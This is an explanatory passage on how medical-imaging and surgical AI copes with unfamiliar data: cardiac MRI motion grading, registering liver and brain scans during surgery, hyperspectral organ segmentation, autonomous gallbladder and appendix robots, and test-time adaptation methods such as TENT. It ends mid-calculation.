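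An automatic quality check could catch the severe cases before they reach a segmentation network. Ranem, Kalkhof and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting respiratory motion artefacts for cardiovascular MRIs to ensure high-quality segmentation*, point out that staff can repeat a spoiled scan easily if they learn about it while the patient is still nearby. In CMRxMotion's other task, ten teams tried to predict the radiologists' grades. The organisers scored them with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

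κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The competition used a weighted version that penalises confusing mild with severe motion more than confusing neighbouring grades. The best team scored 0.631 and graded 72.5% of images correctly. Ranem and colleagues came seventh with 0.433, and the last team scored −0.075.

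Most programs recognised mild motion well but missed many severe cases, which staff most need to rescan. In an automatic system, the missed images would pass to a segmentation network that had not been scored on images of that quality. Newer quality checks may do better, since these programs date from 2022 and were trained on scans from only 20 volunteers, plus any outside data.

The volunteers were also healthy and between 19 and 48 years old. Wang, Qin and colleagues note that children and people with heart failure find it especially hard to hold their breath. In a hospital, the worst images will therefore often show hearts that differ from those in the training data, and the competition did not test this combination.

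## Aligning a scan with a liver or brain deformed by surgery

Breathing moves the liver through roughly the same shapes every few seconds, but surgery can deform it into a shape that no scan has recorded. Surgeons prepare to remove a liver tumour by studying a CT or MRI scan, which shows where the tumour and the large blood vessels lie inside the organ. Software can turn the scan into a three-dimensional model and draw these structures over live video of the operation, a form of augmented reality. However, the model shows the shape the liver had when it was scanned days earlier.

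In keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery, the team inflates the abdomen with gas to make room for the camera and instruments. *Landmark-Free and Scale-Blind Multi-View Registration* (Feng, Loza-Galindo and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in pigs where the gas displaced tissue by 7% to 19% of the organ's extent, which would be 14 to 38 mm on a liver 200 mm wide. Gravity, breathing, neighbouring organs and instruments deform the liver further, and cutting removes tissue that the model still contains. The camera shows only part of the liver's surface, which is smooth and has few distinctive marks.

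Surgeons removing the most common type of primary liver cancer should leave at least 1 cm of healthy tissue around the tumour. *An objective comparison of methods for augmented reality in laparoscopic liver resection* (Ali, Espinel and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers an overlay effective only if it shows a hidden target, such as a tumour, less than 1 cm from its true position. The distance between the two positions is called the target registration error.

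### Landmarks, position and shape

Many methods align the model with the video in three steps:

1. Find landmarks. A surgeon or a network marks the same features on the model and in the video. The usual ones are the ridge along the liver's lower front edge and the falciform ligament, which joins the liver to the abdominal wall. Methods also use the silhouette, but this changes with the camera's position, so it has no fixed counterpart on the model.
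2. Align the model rigidly. The program turns and shifts the model, without changing its shape, until its landmarks line up with those in the video.
3. Deform the model. The program bends it to reduce the mismatch that remains.

In the rigid step, the program looks for the rotation R and translation t that minimise

Σ ‖π(RXᵢ + t) − xᵢ‖²

where Xᵢ is a landmark point on the model, xᵢ is the matching pixel in the video, and π is the camera's projection from three dimensions to two. Some matches will be wrong, so programs often calculate the position from many small random samples of matches and keep the result that agrees with the most others.

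Cui, Pei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preoperative-to-intraoperative Liver Registration for Laparoscopic Surgery via Latent-Grounded Correspondence Constraints* that very different deformations can produce nearly the same image, because a point can move directly towards or away from the camera without changing its pixel. Their deformation step makes the liver model's silhouette overlap with the liver in the image and keeps the matched landmarks together. It also penalises changes in the distances between neighbouring points on the model, which discourages local stretching that would not show in the image.

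Other methods first reconstruct the visible surface in 3D, then fit the model to it. Feng and colleagues do this without landmarks. Because a liver twice as large and twice as far away looks the same to a single camera, their program must estimate a scale s as well as a rotation R and translation t, so that each model point p moves to sRp + t. When they instead set the scale by comparing the extent of the visible surface with that of the whole model, the share of synthetic tests that met their strict accuracy limits fell from 79% to 2%.

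### Elastic models

The third step needs a rule for how tissue bends. A biomechanical model supplies one by treating the liver as an elastic solid. Software divides the organ into a mesh of small tetrahedra (solids with four triangular faces) and calculates how far each corner moves before the elastic forces balance the forces from outside. This is the finite-element method. For small deformations, it amounts to solving

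K · u = f

where u lists the displacements of all the corners, f lists the forces on them, and the matrix K describes how strongly the mesh resists. Larger deformations change K as the organ bends, so the program has to solve the problem repeatedly.

Two numbers describe a simple elastic material. Young's modulus measures stiffness. *PIVOTS* (Liu, Güttner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is below 2.5 kilopascals in healthy liver and can reach 16 kilopascals in diseased liver. Poisson's ratio measures how much the material bulges sideways when it is squeezed, and a value of 0.5 means that its volume does not change.

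The model also needs boundary conditions, which specify where ligaments hold the organ still and where other organs and the gas press on its surface. Without any fixed point, the equation has no unique solution, because the whole liver could shift or rotate without elastic resistance. These conditions are the hardest part to obtain during surgery, since the forces on a patient's liver are hard to measure. The liver's stiffness is also usually unknown before the operation.

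### Many interiors for one visible surface

*Toward Reliable AR-Guided Surgical Navigation* (2025) uses a matrix Φ to extract the displacements of the surface from those of the whole mesh:

u_surface = Φ · u

The mesh has vertices inside the organ as well as on its surface, so many different displacements u share the same u_surface. An elastic model rules out displacements that would require implausible forces inside the organ. This might be enough if the camera captured the entire surface, but it captures only one side, and the forces on the hidden side could take many values.

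Suppose a uniform slab of liver is 100 mm thick and has a tumour halfway down. The camera shows that the top has sunk by 20 mm. If the displacement changes evenly with depth, the tumour has moved by

(displacement of the top + displacement of the underside) / 2

If the underside rests on something firm and has not moved, the tumour is 10 mm lower than before. If the whole slab has sunk together, it is 20 mm lower. The video looks the same in both cases, but the tumour positions differ by the entire 1 cm margin. The program needs the position of the underside to tell the two cases apart. Measuring stiffness would not distinguish them, because stiffness does not appear in this calculation.

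The visible surface can even leave the position of the whole organ uncertain, because a patch of smooth liver may fit the model in several places. In 100 synthetic tests by Feng and colleagues, the median error at hidden targets was only 0.47 mm, but target error correlated only weakly with how well the surfaces matched (0.18). In two tests, the estimated target positions were off by 27.5 and 58.3 mm, although the surface error was only 9 to 10 mm.

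Bending the model can hide such mistakes. Using video frames from five patients, Feng and colleagues scaled every liver to the same size, fitted each model to half of the visible points and measured the distance to the other half. Their own rigid alignment had a median surface error of 14.2 mm, which bending reduced to 9.9 mm. Alignments from Lepard, a general-purpose matching program trained on indoor scenes, started with an error of 45.4 mm. Bending reduced it to 10.7 mm, but deformed the liver more than twice as much. On a computer-rendered liver that had not deformed, the procedure still produced a deformation equal to 6.1% of the organ's diameter. A good fit at the surface is therefore weak evidence that the tumour is in the right place.

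### Networks trained on simulated deformations

An elastic model can be slow to solve, and someone has to choose its boundary conditions. A network can learn from thousands of solved examples before the operation and then estimate the deformation in a fraction of a second. An early example is V2S-Net, which Pfeiffer, Riediger and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Rigid Volume to Surface Registration using a Data-Driven Biomechanical Model*, trained without any real organs. They made each training example as follows:

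1. Generate a random organ-like shape and fill it with tetrahedra.
2. Fix one random area of the surface in place and apply up to three random forces elsewhere.
3. Use the finite-element method to calculate the deformed shape and the displacement of every point.
4. Cut out a random patch of the deformed surface, then add noise and gaps to imitate a reconstruction from video.

The network received the original shape and the patch, and learned to predict the displacement throughout the organ. Training and validation used about 80,000 simulations, and the trained network took about 0.13 seconds to process a new case.

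Pfeiffer and colleagues tested the network on CT scans of two patients, each scanned after breathing in and after breathing out. Between the scans, branching points of blood vessels inside the liver moved an average of 21.4 mm in one patient and 28.3 mm in the other. After registration, the remaining errors were 5.7 and 4.8 mm. This was an encouraging result for a network trained without data from real livers, but the test was easier than registration during surgery because the scans showed the liver's whole surface.

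They tested partial surfaces on simulated deformations of a real patient's liver. The largest error was 1.5 cm in one example and 6.4 cm in another, where the visible patch had no distinctive shape. They called such results "incorrect but plausible" deformations and concluded that which part of the liver is visible matters more than how much. For real keyhole surgery, they could judge the results only by eye.

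Simulations have since become more elaborate. Liu, Güttner and colleagues trained their network, PIVOTS, on 193,563 simulated examples that included gravity and used springs to imitate ligaments and the pressure of other organs. They also made the tissue harder to compress, with a Poisson's ratio of 0.45 to 0.48 instead of the 0.35 used in 2020. A block of tissue squeezed by 10% in one direction and free to bulge in the others loses roughly (1 − 2ν) × 10% of its volume, where ν is Poisson's ratio. That is 3% for ν = 0.35 but only 0.6% for ν = 0.47, so the 2020 network learned from simulated livers that shrank more under pressure.

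The simulated livers still differ from real ones. Each has the same stiffness throughout, whereas a real liver contains vessels and perhaps a hard tumour. The simulated stiffness ranges from 3 to 30 kilopascals, which excludes healthy liver as Liu, Güttner and colleagues describe it, although measurements vary with the method. The simulations also leave out cutting. This distribution shift is unusual because the developers choose the training distribution but cannot measure the one they are trying to imitate. Liu, Güttner and colleagues list several collections of real registration pairs, the largest of which has 112 pairs from an artificial liver. For living livers during surgery, they list only one pig's liver in 12 states and four human patients.

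It is also unclear how much realistic physics helps. Feng and colleagues restricted their deformations to combinations of patterns from elastic simulations, then repeated the test with generic smooth patterns that contained no information about livers. The surface error was 9.9 mm with the simulated patterns and 10.1 or 10.2 mm with the generic ones. The simulated patterns may still give better positions inside the organ, but nobody can check this with the patient data because the true positions are unknown.

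### The P2ILF challenge

P2ILF, a public competition held in 2022, gave researchers a common test for aligning liver models with video from keyhole surgery. Ali and colleagues collected data from 11 patients at a hospital in Clermont-Ferrand, France. Teams received 167 images from nine patients for training. The organisers held back 16 images from the other two patients, one with cirrhosis and one without. Six teams took part, and five attempted the full alignment.

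Only the landmarks on the three-dimensional models were scored in millimetres. The average error was 26.2 mm for the best team, about 32 mm for two others, and 95 mm for the fourth. Even the best team's landmarks were therefore too inaccurate to guide an alignment to within 1 cm by themselves.

To score the alignment, the organisers projected the model's correct landmarks into the image and measured their largest distance from the landmarks that annotators had drawn there. The best team had a mean error of 393 pixels, about a fifth of the width of a 1,920-pixel-wide image, and the other teams had errors of 665 to 908 pixels. A pixel does not correspond to a fixed number of millimetres, because the same error in the image is a larger distance in the body when the liver is further from the camera.

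The winning team's program started from 30 random positions and adjusted each one until the model's landmarks approached those in the image. It took more than three minutes per case, including landmark detection. Every team aligned the liver rigidly, ignoring its change of shape. Ali and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was ready for clinical use.

Cui and colleagues later used the nine training patients, keeping one for testing. After rigid alignment, their method had a mean landmark error of 91 pixels on that patient, compared with 118 for the challenge winner's method. After deformation, their error fell to 76 pixels. (These are averages, so they can't be compared with the 393 pixels above.) But the camera's position was still off by 42 mm, and its angle by more than 45°. This can happen because outlines can match well even when the alignment is wrong. One challenge entry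 that matched only silhouettes overlapped the real liver's silhouette better than any other entry they tested, yet its landmark error was 348 pixels.

### Checking accuracy when the true deformation is unknown

Ideally, researchers would scan the patient's whole liver during surgery and compare the result with the overlay. Ali and colleagues explain that this requires rigorous ethical approval and equipment that operating theatres don't normally have. Most studies use substitutes, each with a different weakness. A simulation provides the exact displacement of every point, but the tissue isn't real. An artificial liver physically deforms and can contain markers, but it doesn't bleed or move with breathing. Pairs of scans taken at different stages of breathing show real tissue, but not the effects of gas or instruments. Landmarks in a video frame come from real surgery, but they lie on the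 surface, and researchers can use them to measure errors only in two dimensions.

*A Methodology and Clinical Dataset with Ground-truth to Evaluate Registration Accuracy Quantitatively* compares the overlay with tumour positions measured during keyhole operations, which is closer to what surgeons need. Rabbani, Calvet and colleagues located the tumours with a small ultrasound probe placed on the liver, and worked out the probe's position relative to the camera. Errors in the ultrasound outline or the probe's position also affect the result.

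*Tumour-focused 3D-2D Registration in Liver Laparoscopy* (Zohaib, Ozgur and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new methods on 27 frames from the four patients in this collection. The table gives target registration errors in millimetres.

| Method | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid alignment by hand | 16.8 | 24.4 | 33.4 | 15.4 |
| Elastic model, contours marked by hand | 11.1 | 27.6 | 29.7 | 15.5 |
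| Automatic landmarks, rigid alignment | 7.4 | 53.0 | 8.5 | 18.6 |
| Network trained for each patient | 20.3 | 46.5 | 17.3 | 16.7 |
| Liver surface plus ultrasound (2025) | 4.2 | failed | 10.3 | 14.2 |
| Tumour only, from ultrasound (2026) | 3.8 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 5.6 |

No method that relied on the visible surface alone kept its error below 10 mm in all four patients. Patient 2's tumour was 11.5 mm across, so an average error of 24 mm or more would usually put the overlay entirely outside it. The elastic model was clearly better than manual rigid alignment in patient 1, somewhat better in patient 3, and no better in the other two. This fits the slab example, in which a model of elasticity cannot make up for missing information about the hidden side.

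Kalantari and colleagues' 2025 method adds ultrasound but still aligns the whole liver, and takes about five minutes per frame. Zohaib and colleagues' 2026 method ignores most of the liver. Before surgery, the program cuts the tumour model along at least 24,000 planes that the ultrasound probe might later image. During surgery, it finds the 15 cuts that best match the tumour's current ultrasound outline, compares them with up to three earlier outlines to rule out mirror images, and refines the best five. It then places the complete tumour in the camera view. This takes about 4.7 seconds and avoids inferring the position of deep tissue from the surface.

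The last row of the table probably overstates the new method's accuracy, because its input and the reference position both come from the same ultrasound outlines, so a mistake in an outline could go unnoticed. Zohaib and colleagues partly allowed for this by adding errors of 5 mm and 5° to the probe's position, which the figures in the table include. With these errors and three earlier outlines, 26 of the 27 frames met the 10 mm limit. They report success in every frame, but that requires a different number of earlier outlines for different patients, and a surgeon would have to choose the number without knowing the error. For patient 2, the largest distance between outlines was still 15 to 23 mm. In a larger test on 21 tumour models with simulated ultrasound, about 91% of alignments met the limit, and the method worked less well on tumours longer than the probe.

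A team without an ultrasound image of the tumour can still look for signs that an alignment has failed. Feng and colleagues calculate several candidate alignments by different methods and withhold the overlay when they disagree too much. In their five patients, this check kept 56 of 92 frames and lowered the share of frames with gross surface errors after rigid alignment from 12.0% to 5.4%. The three failures that passed the check all came from one patient. The check could also miss a failure if all the candidates make the same mistake on an ambiguous surface.

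### Brain shift

Brain surgeons have used a similar map for longer. A neuronavigation system tracks the surgeon's instruments and shows their position on an MRI scan made before the operation. It works well at first because the skull holds the brain in place. Once the surgeon opens the skull and the dura, the tough membrane beneath it, fluid drains and the brain sags under gravity. Swelling and tumour removal deform it further. This deformation, called brain shift, can exceed a centimetre at the brain's surface.

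*The Brain Resection Multimodal Image Registration (ReMIND2Reg) 2025 Challenge* (Dorent, Rigolo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the map becomes less accurate as the operation goes on. The map may be least reliable when the surgeon reaches the edge of the tumour, where the risk of damaging healthy brain is highest.

A scan during surgery can show the inside of the brain, whereas keyhole video shows only the surface of the liver. MRI gives the clearest picture but requires an expensive, specially equipped operating room and interrupts the operation. Ultrasound is portable and produces a three-dimensional image within minutes, but the image is noisy and has less contrast between tissues. Registration software can warp the detailed MRI scan made before surgery to match the new ultrasound image. This is difficult because the two images look very different and, once the tumour has been removed,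 part of the MRI scan has no counterpart in the ultrasound.

The ReMIND collection contains MRI and ultrasound scans from brain tumour operations at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston between 2018 and 2024. The ReMIND2Reg challenge uses it to test alignment after tumour removal. The challenge's 2025 edition had 99 patients for training, five for validation and ten for a private test.

The true deformation is unknown here too, so Dorent and colleagues used an extra ultrasound image made before the surgeon opened the dura. The brain has hardly moved by then, so a simple alignment can transfer points from this image to the MRI scan. Two experts then looked for the same points, such as the corners of grooves between the brain's folds, in the ultrasound made after tumour removal. They kept only the points they agreed on, about ten per patient. In an earlier study with a similar procedure,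 experts' positions differed by an average of 1.89 mm, and the extra transfer to MRI may add to that. Experts can only use points they recognise in both images, so the alignment may be least well tested in the most disturbed tissue.

*What neurosurgeons need to see* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 challenge had a mean error of 4.42 mm. On the study's own patients, also scanned after tumour removal, the strongest conventional registration program had an error of 5.85 mm, compared with 2.87 mm on the 2024 challenge data. The study used unprocessed scans, whereas the challenge organisers had already roughly aligned theirs. The study also gave more weight to points near the cavity left by the tumour.

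The timing of the ultrasound strongly affects such comparisons. Another method achieved errors of 2.08 to 2.28 mm on older public datasets, but these mostly use ultrasound taken before the surgeon opened the dura, when there was little brain shift to correct. These low errors therefore do not show that the method would work at the end of an operation.

The brain programs had errors of 4 to 6 mm, lower than most of the liver results, but they also had ultrasound images of tissue beneath the surface, which made their problem easier. The liver method with the lowest errors also used information from beneath the surface. For a small, deep tumour, another image of the organ's interior may therefore help more than a better elastic model.

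## Recognising and operating on unfamiliar anatomy

A network that labels a live camera image during surgery can recognise an organ by its colour and texture, or by its surroundings. Those surroundings keep changing as staff cover organs with cloth, reach into view with gloved hands, and sometimes remove a whole organ. A robot has a harder task, because it must act on what it recognises and each action changes the scene again.

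### A camera with 100 colours

In *Semantic segmentation of surgical hyperspectral images under geometric domain shifts* (2023), Sellner, Seidlitz and colleagues tested how well segmentation works when familiar organs appear in unfamiliar surroundings, which they call a geometric domain shift. They took 600 images of 33 pigs during open surgery and labelled 18 kinds of tissue, plus a background class for cloth, gloves and metal.

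An ordinary camera records three broad bands of light: red, green and blue. Their hyperspectral camera recorded 100 narrow bands, from green light at 500 nanometres to infrared at 1,000. Each pixel therefore holds a spectrum of 100 brightness values, which depends on the molecules in the tissue, especially haemoglobin. Before training, the team divided each value by the sum of all 100:

ŝₖ = sₖ / Σⱼ sⱼ

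A patch of liver then gives the same numbers whether the lamp is near or far. But the camera has practical drawbacks. *Handling Geometric Domain Shifts in Semantic Segmentation* (Seidlitz, Sellner and colleagues, 2024), the longer journal version of the study, reports that one image takes about seven seconds and that the team had to switch off other lights and close the blinds.

On 166 ordinary surgical images from five pigs that were not in the training set, a U-Net reached a mean Dice score of 0.86 with the full spectra and 0.83 with colour images computed from the same data.

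### Organs isolated, removed and hidden

Sellner, Seidlitz and colleagues then changed the surroundings in three ways:

- To isolate an organ, they covered everything else with surgical cloth and took 94 new images. They also simulated isolation by blanking out the other organs or replacing them with background.
- To remove an organ, they blanked it out or replaced it with background in existing images. Real removals would have required too many animals.
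- To test hidden organs, they used 142 images in which gloved hands covered part of the scene, and trained the network only on images without hands.

The Dice score fell by 5% to 45% with full spectra and by 10% to 46% with colour images, depending on the test. A fall of 45% reduces a score of 0.86 to about 0.47. The team was surprised that the spectra did not limit the fall more, since each spectral pixel contains so much information about the tissue.

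The gallbladder's score fell the most, dropping by 63% when the liver was removed. On average, the liver makes up 83.9% of the gallbladder's border, so the network had apparently learned to find the gallbladder partly by finding the liver. These removal scores are worst cases, because the team counted only the most harmful removal for each organ. The scores for liver and muscle did not fall, whichever other organ was removed.

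Seidlitz and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the networks relied on surrounding organs. They compared networks that see the whole image with networks that see only small patches or a single pixel. The more of the image a network could see, the more its score fell when organs were isolated or removed. The single-pixel network, which can't use surroundings at all, lost nothing. It was also the least accurate network on ordinary images, so removing context altogether is a poor remedy. (Its scores on isolated organs even rose, but partly because the cloth hid the borders between organs, where it made many of its mistakes.)

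The CT networks that failed to recognise a spleen on the wrong side of the body had a similar weakness, but they relied on an organ's position rather than its neighbours.

### Pasting organs into other images

The remedy is a form of data augmentation called Organ Transplantation. During training, a program picks an organ in one image and copies all its pixels, along with their labels, into another. If m is 1 inside the chosen organ in image B and 0 elsewhere, the altered version of image A and its labels are

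x′ = m · x_B + (1 − m) · x_A

y′ = m · y_B + (1 − m) · y_A

A pasted stomach may land on top of a spleen or beside a lung. It keeps its shape and texture, so a model can still use these to identify it, but can't rely on the neighbouring organs. The pasted organ also covers whatever was underneath, which imitates an organ being removed or hidden by a gloved hand. Random elastic warps can't remove an organ or give it new neighbours.

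Organ Transplantation raised the Dice score by 9% to 90% with full spectra and by 9% to 67% with colour images, compared with the same network without the augmentation. On the real images of isolated and partly hidden organs, performance returned to about the level on ordinary scenes. The average gain was smallest for scenes with gloved hands, although the score for the pancreas nearly quadrupled there. Accuracy on ordinary images also rose slightly, even though the network relied less on context.

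Organ Transplantation also ranked first on all six shifted test sets against other augmentations, including ones that black out rectangles or swap them between images. Seidlitz and colleagues suggest that it did better because it preserves natural organ borders. The pasted scenes are anatomically implausible, which supports the earlier suggestion that augmented images don't need to look realistic to be useful.

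The team chose the augmentation's settings using only ordinary and simulated images, so the real shifted images were a fair test. Organ removal was tested only on simulated images, with a blank patch in place of the organ. After a real removal, surgeons may see a raw surface, and the neighbouring tissue may have moved. Keyhole surgery would be another test, since the camera is closer, fewer organs are visible and the tissue deforms more.

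### Altered blood supply and other species

Organ Transplantation leaves the spectrum of each organ unchanged, so it can't prepare a network for tissue that itself looks different. For example, tissue changes colour when a surgeon clamps its blood vessels. Researchers can't cut off the blood supply to a patient's tissue just to collect training images, but they can do so in anaesthetised animals.

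In *Xeno-learning*, Sellner, Studier-Fischer and colleagues (2024) tested whether animal images could fill this gap. They collected 13,874 hyperspectral images from pigs, rats and 230 human patients. Networks trained on one species failed on another, even when trained with Organ Transplantation. The Dice score fell by 44% from pigs to rats and by 56% from rats to humans. Adding animal images to the human training set did not help with human tissue either. The spectrum of a pig's pancreas, for instance, was closer to that of a human colon or small bowel than to that of a human pancreas.

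But the change caused by poor blood supply was similar in all three species. In the kidney, it included a dip in reflected light at around 750 nanometres. The team therefore transferred the change instead of the images. From pairs of healthy and poorly supplied tissue in an animal, a program learns a matrix W and a vector b such that

s_altered ≈ W · s_healthy + b

It then applies W and b to healthy human kidneys in the training images, which gives the network examples of human kidneys with a poor blood supply. (The forecasts for head and neck radiotherapy used the same idea when they borrowed an earlier patient's change in shape.)

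This substantially improved segmentation of human kidneys with poor blood supply, which the team had photographed when the condition arose during real operations. Poor blood supply had caused a major drop in segmentation performance only for the kidney, so the evidence of benefit in humans comes from one organ. However, the altered training spectra moved closer to the human test spectra across several organs, by 20.5% on average when the change came from pigs and 26.5% when it came from rats.

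The team then applied the unmodified method to a green dye that surgeons inject to check blood flow. Transferring the dye's effect between species raised the Dice score by an average of 0.39 in pigs and 0.28 in rats. For pig livers the gain was 0.96, meaning the network went from missing almost the whole organ to outlining it almost perfectly. There were no human images with the dye, so the results show transfer only between animals. The method also treats each pixel separately and can't reproduce changes in texture, such as those scarring might cause.

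### A robot that clips and cuts

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a controller for one stage of gallbladder removal, in which a surgeon closes the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery with clips and then cuts them. The controller operated a research version of the da Vinci, a robot that a surgeon normally steers from a console.

The stage consists of 17 tasks. The robot grasps the gallbladder, then places three clips on each tube and cuts it, returning to a starting position after every clip and cut. Even if each task succeeded 97% of the time, the robot would complete all 17 only about 60% of the time (0.97¹⁷) if nobody could repair a failure.

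SRT-H therefore has two levels, so that it can notice and correct mistakes. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news summary of the study, describes the timing:

1. Every three seconds, a planning network examines the five most recent camera frames. It produces the next task in words, a possible correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that states whether a correction is necessary.
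2. If the flag is on, a second network receives the correction. Otherwise it receives the task. It combines this instruction with images from the main camera and from two small cameras on the instruments, and produces about two seconds of movement.

Both networks learned by imitating recorded human demonstrations. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection, which contains 13,188 normal demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries. For each recovery, the operator deliberately started from a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and showed how to continue. A robot trained only on normal demonstrations would cause its own distribution shift, because its first small error would put it in a situation missing from its training data.

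The collection has much less anatomical variety than its size suggests. All the demonstrations came from 34 pig gallbladders, an average of about 540 demonstrations per organ. The operators could repeat tasks on the same organ because they used non-locking clips and did not cut until the last attempt. One operator recorded 31 of the 34 organs.

### Eight organs outside the body

Kim, Chen and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data, and it completed all 17 tasks on every one. According to ZME Science, it corrected itself an average of six times per procedure. In videos on the *SRT-H* project page, the clip applier overshoots its target or reaches for both tubes at once, and the planner then redirects it. Another video shows the robot working on tissue stained with red dye to imitate blood, a condition that was also absent from its training data.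 This suggests that it can tolerate a change of appearance, but the page gives no success rate.

The planner chose the right task 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was necessary 95% of the time, but it chose the right correction only 70% of the time. The robot could still succeed because the planner looked again three seconds later, which is enough to recover from a missed grasp but would not undo a cut to the wrong tube.

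Even for organs like the ones tested, eight successes out of eight give an exact 95% confidence interval of 63% to 100% for the true success rate. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took about 41% longer.

The anatomy was also unusually orderly. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of organs from the collection because of abnormalities such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. If the team selected the test organs in the same way, the experiment left out the organs whose tubes are hardest to tell apart. People had also cleared the tissue around the tubes beforehand. During the recordings, a third robot arm and a rack held the organ still, and a clamp kept bile from leaking.

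The robot worked without human intervention during its tasks, but people changed its instruments and loaded the clips. The organs did not bleed or move with breathing, and no surrounding body blocked the camera's view. The result is therefore good evidence that a robot can handle ordinary differences between prepared organs, but little evidence that it could operate on an inflamed or bleeding gallbladder in a patient.

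### Further steps and living animals

Other groups have worked on some of the missing parts. In *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (2025), Oh, Borgioli and colleagues built a robot that separates the gallbladder from the liver, also on pig organs outside the body. A segmentation network finds the boundary between the two organs, and one arm stretches the gallbladder while the other cuts. Because each cut changes that boundary, the team added a separate label for the exposed surface of the liver. *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that sucks away blood and seals the source with heat under human supervision. The robot operated on a spleen outside the body with fluid pumped through it.

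No test of SRT-H in a living animal appears to have been published, but other robots have operated on live animals. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reports that its system pulled back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal. In July 2026, the American College of Surgeons reported that humanoid robots had removed a gallbladder from a live animal, but surgeons controlled every movement, so the operation did not test autonomy.

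The closest successor to SRT-H removes the appendix in rabbits. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations in four live rabbits. They trained a network on these recordings to control two robot arms, which cut tissue with an electric current, and tested it in four other live rabbits. The robot completed the operation in three of them, taking 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the network could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

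The surgeon supervised throughout and gave the network the current phase of the operation. Yee and colleagues had built a second network to recognise the phase from the camera, but its output matched the surgeon's labels on only 24.6% of steps. They attribute this to the different camera view during robotic surgery, so the failure looks more like acquisition shift than a problem with the rabbits' anatomy. In simulation, relying on a phase network trained on demonstration videos cut the share of successful approaches from 81% to 25%. SRT-H also depends on a network to select the next step, and that network's 97% accuracy was measured in a setting much like the one it was trained in.

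The rabbit study also examined whether training on dead tissue helps on live tissue. With only a quarter of the live demonstrations, training on cadavers first reduced the prediction error from 1.413 to 1.221. With all of them, it made almost no difference (1.173 against 1.157). Yee and colleagues conclude that a robot for live tissue must learn from live tissue. This goes further than their evidence, because they did not test a cadaver-only network in a living rabbit.

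Prediction error may also be the wrong measure. In the team's simulations, retraining more of the image network lowered the error on held-out demonstrations from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs with unsafe pressure at the point where an instrument enters the body rose from 6% to 69%. A network that copies a surgeon's recorded movements more closely can still be more dangerous when its own movements determine what it sees next.

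## Adapting a model during use: a comparison of twenty methods

Most remedies in the earlier sections need something a hospital may not have, such as labelled scans of the new patients or the original training data. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model, or its input images, using only the unlabelled scans that arrive during use. Patient-specific fine-tuning for rectal tumours, by contrast, used an expert's outlines on scans of the same patient.

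Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared twenty methods on seven types of medical image in MedSeg-TTA, the benchmark presented in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*. For each type, they trained a standard U-Net on one dataset (the source) and adapted it to another (the target). Every method started from the same network, received the target images in the same order, and had no access to source scans or target labels.

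### Four families of methods

The benchmark includes five methods from each of four families. Methods in the first family change the input so that it looks more like the training images. One of them, SFDA-FSM, works on spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns that add up to an image. Each frequency has an amplitude, which gives the strength of the pattern, and a phase, which gives its position. The method swaps in source-like amplitudes for the coarsest patterns and keeps every phase:

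new amplitude = M · A_source + (1 − M) · A_target

Here M is 1 for the lowest frequencies and 0 for the rest. When the result is turned back into an image, the overall brightness and contrast are different, but the edges have barely moved.

Feature alignment works inside the network. DANN uses adversarial training, like some of the corrected chest X-ray models, but its second network (the discriminator) tries to tell source scans from target scans instead of identifying the patient's group. Training updates the weights θ of the encoder, which computes the features, as follows:

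θ ← θ − η · (∂L_seg/∂θ − λ · ∂L_disc/∂θ)

L_seg is the segmentation loss, L_disc the discriminator's loss, η the step size and λ the weight on fooling the discriminator. This original form needs the labelled source scans, which MedSeg-TTA does not allow, so the benchmark's version must work differently.

Output regularisation adjusts the network until its predictions have some desirable property. TENT, the best-known example, makes them more confident.

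The last family imposes prior knowledge, for instance about an organ's size or shape. AdaMI adds geometric constraints, such as the expected area of the predicted region. In simplified form, its loss is

H + λ · (V − V₀)²

where H measures the uncertainty of the predictions, V is the predicted size and V₀ the expected size.

### One update of TENT

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, developed the method for everyday images. They had noticed that confident predictions tend to be correct and that damaged images make a network less confident. Their measure of uncertainty is the entropy of a prediction,

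H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

where p_c is the probability of label c. Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and highest when every label is equally likely. For a segmentation, TENT averages it over all the voxels.

TENT changes only the network's normalisation layers, which rescale each channel of features in two steps:

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ, then x′ = γ · x̄ + β

The mean μ and standard deviation σ normally come from the training data, and γ and β are learned weights. For each new batch of images, TENT does the following:

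1. It discards the old μ and σ and calculates new ones from the batch.
2. It makes its predictions and calculates their average entropy H.
3. It moves γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers H: γ ← γ − η · ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η · ∂H/∂β.
4. It uses the new γ and β for the next batch.

All other weights stay fixed. The γ and β values make up less than 1% of the network.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose one channel gives the probability that a voxel belongs to the bladder, p = 1/(1 + e^(−x′)), with γ = 1 and β = 0. Voxels A and B both lie outside the bladder. Voxel A is in a fluid-filled cyst and has x̄ = 2, so the network gives it an 88% probability of being bladder. Voxel B has x̄ = −0.1 and a probability of 48%, so the network correctly excludes it.

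The slope of the entropy with respect to x′ is −x′ · p · (1 − p), which is −0.210 for A and 0.025 for B. Averaged over both voxels, this gives

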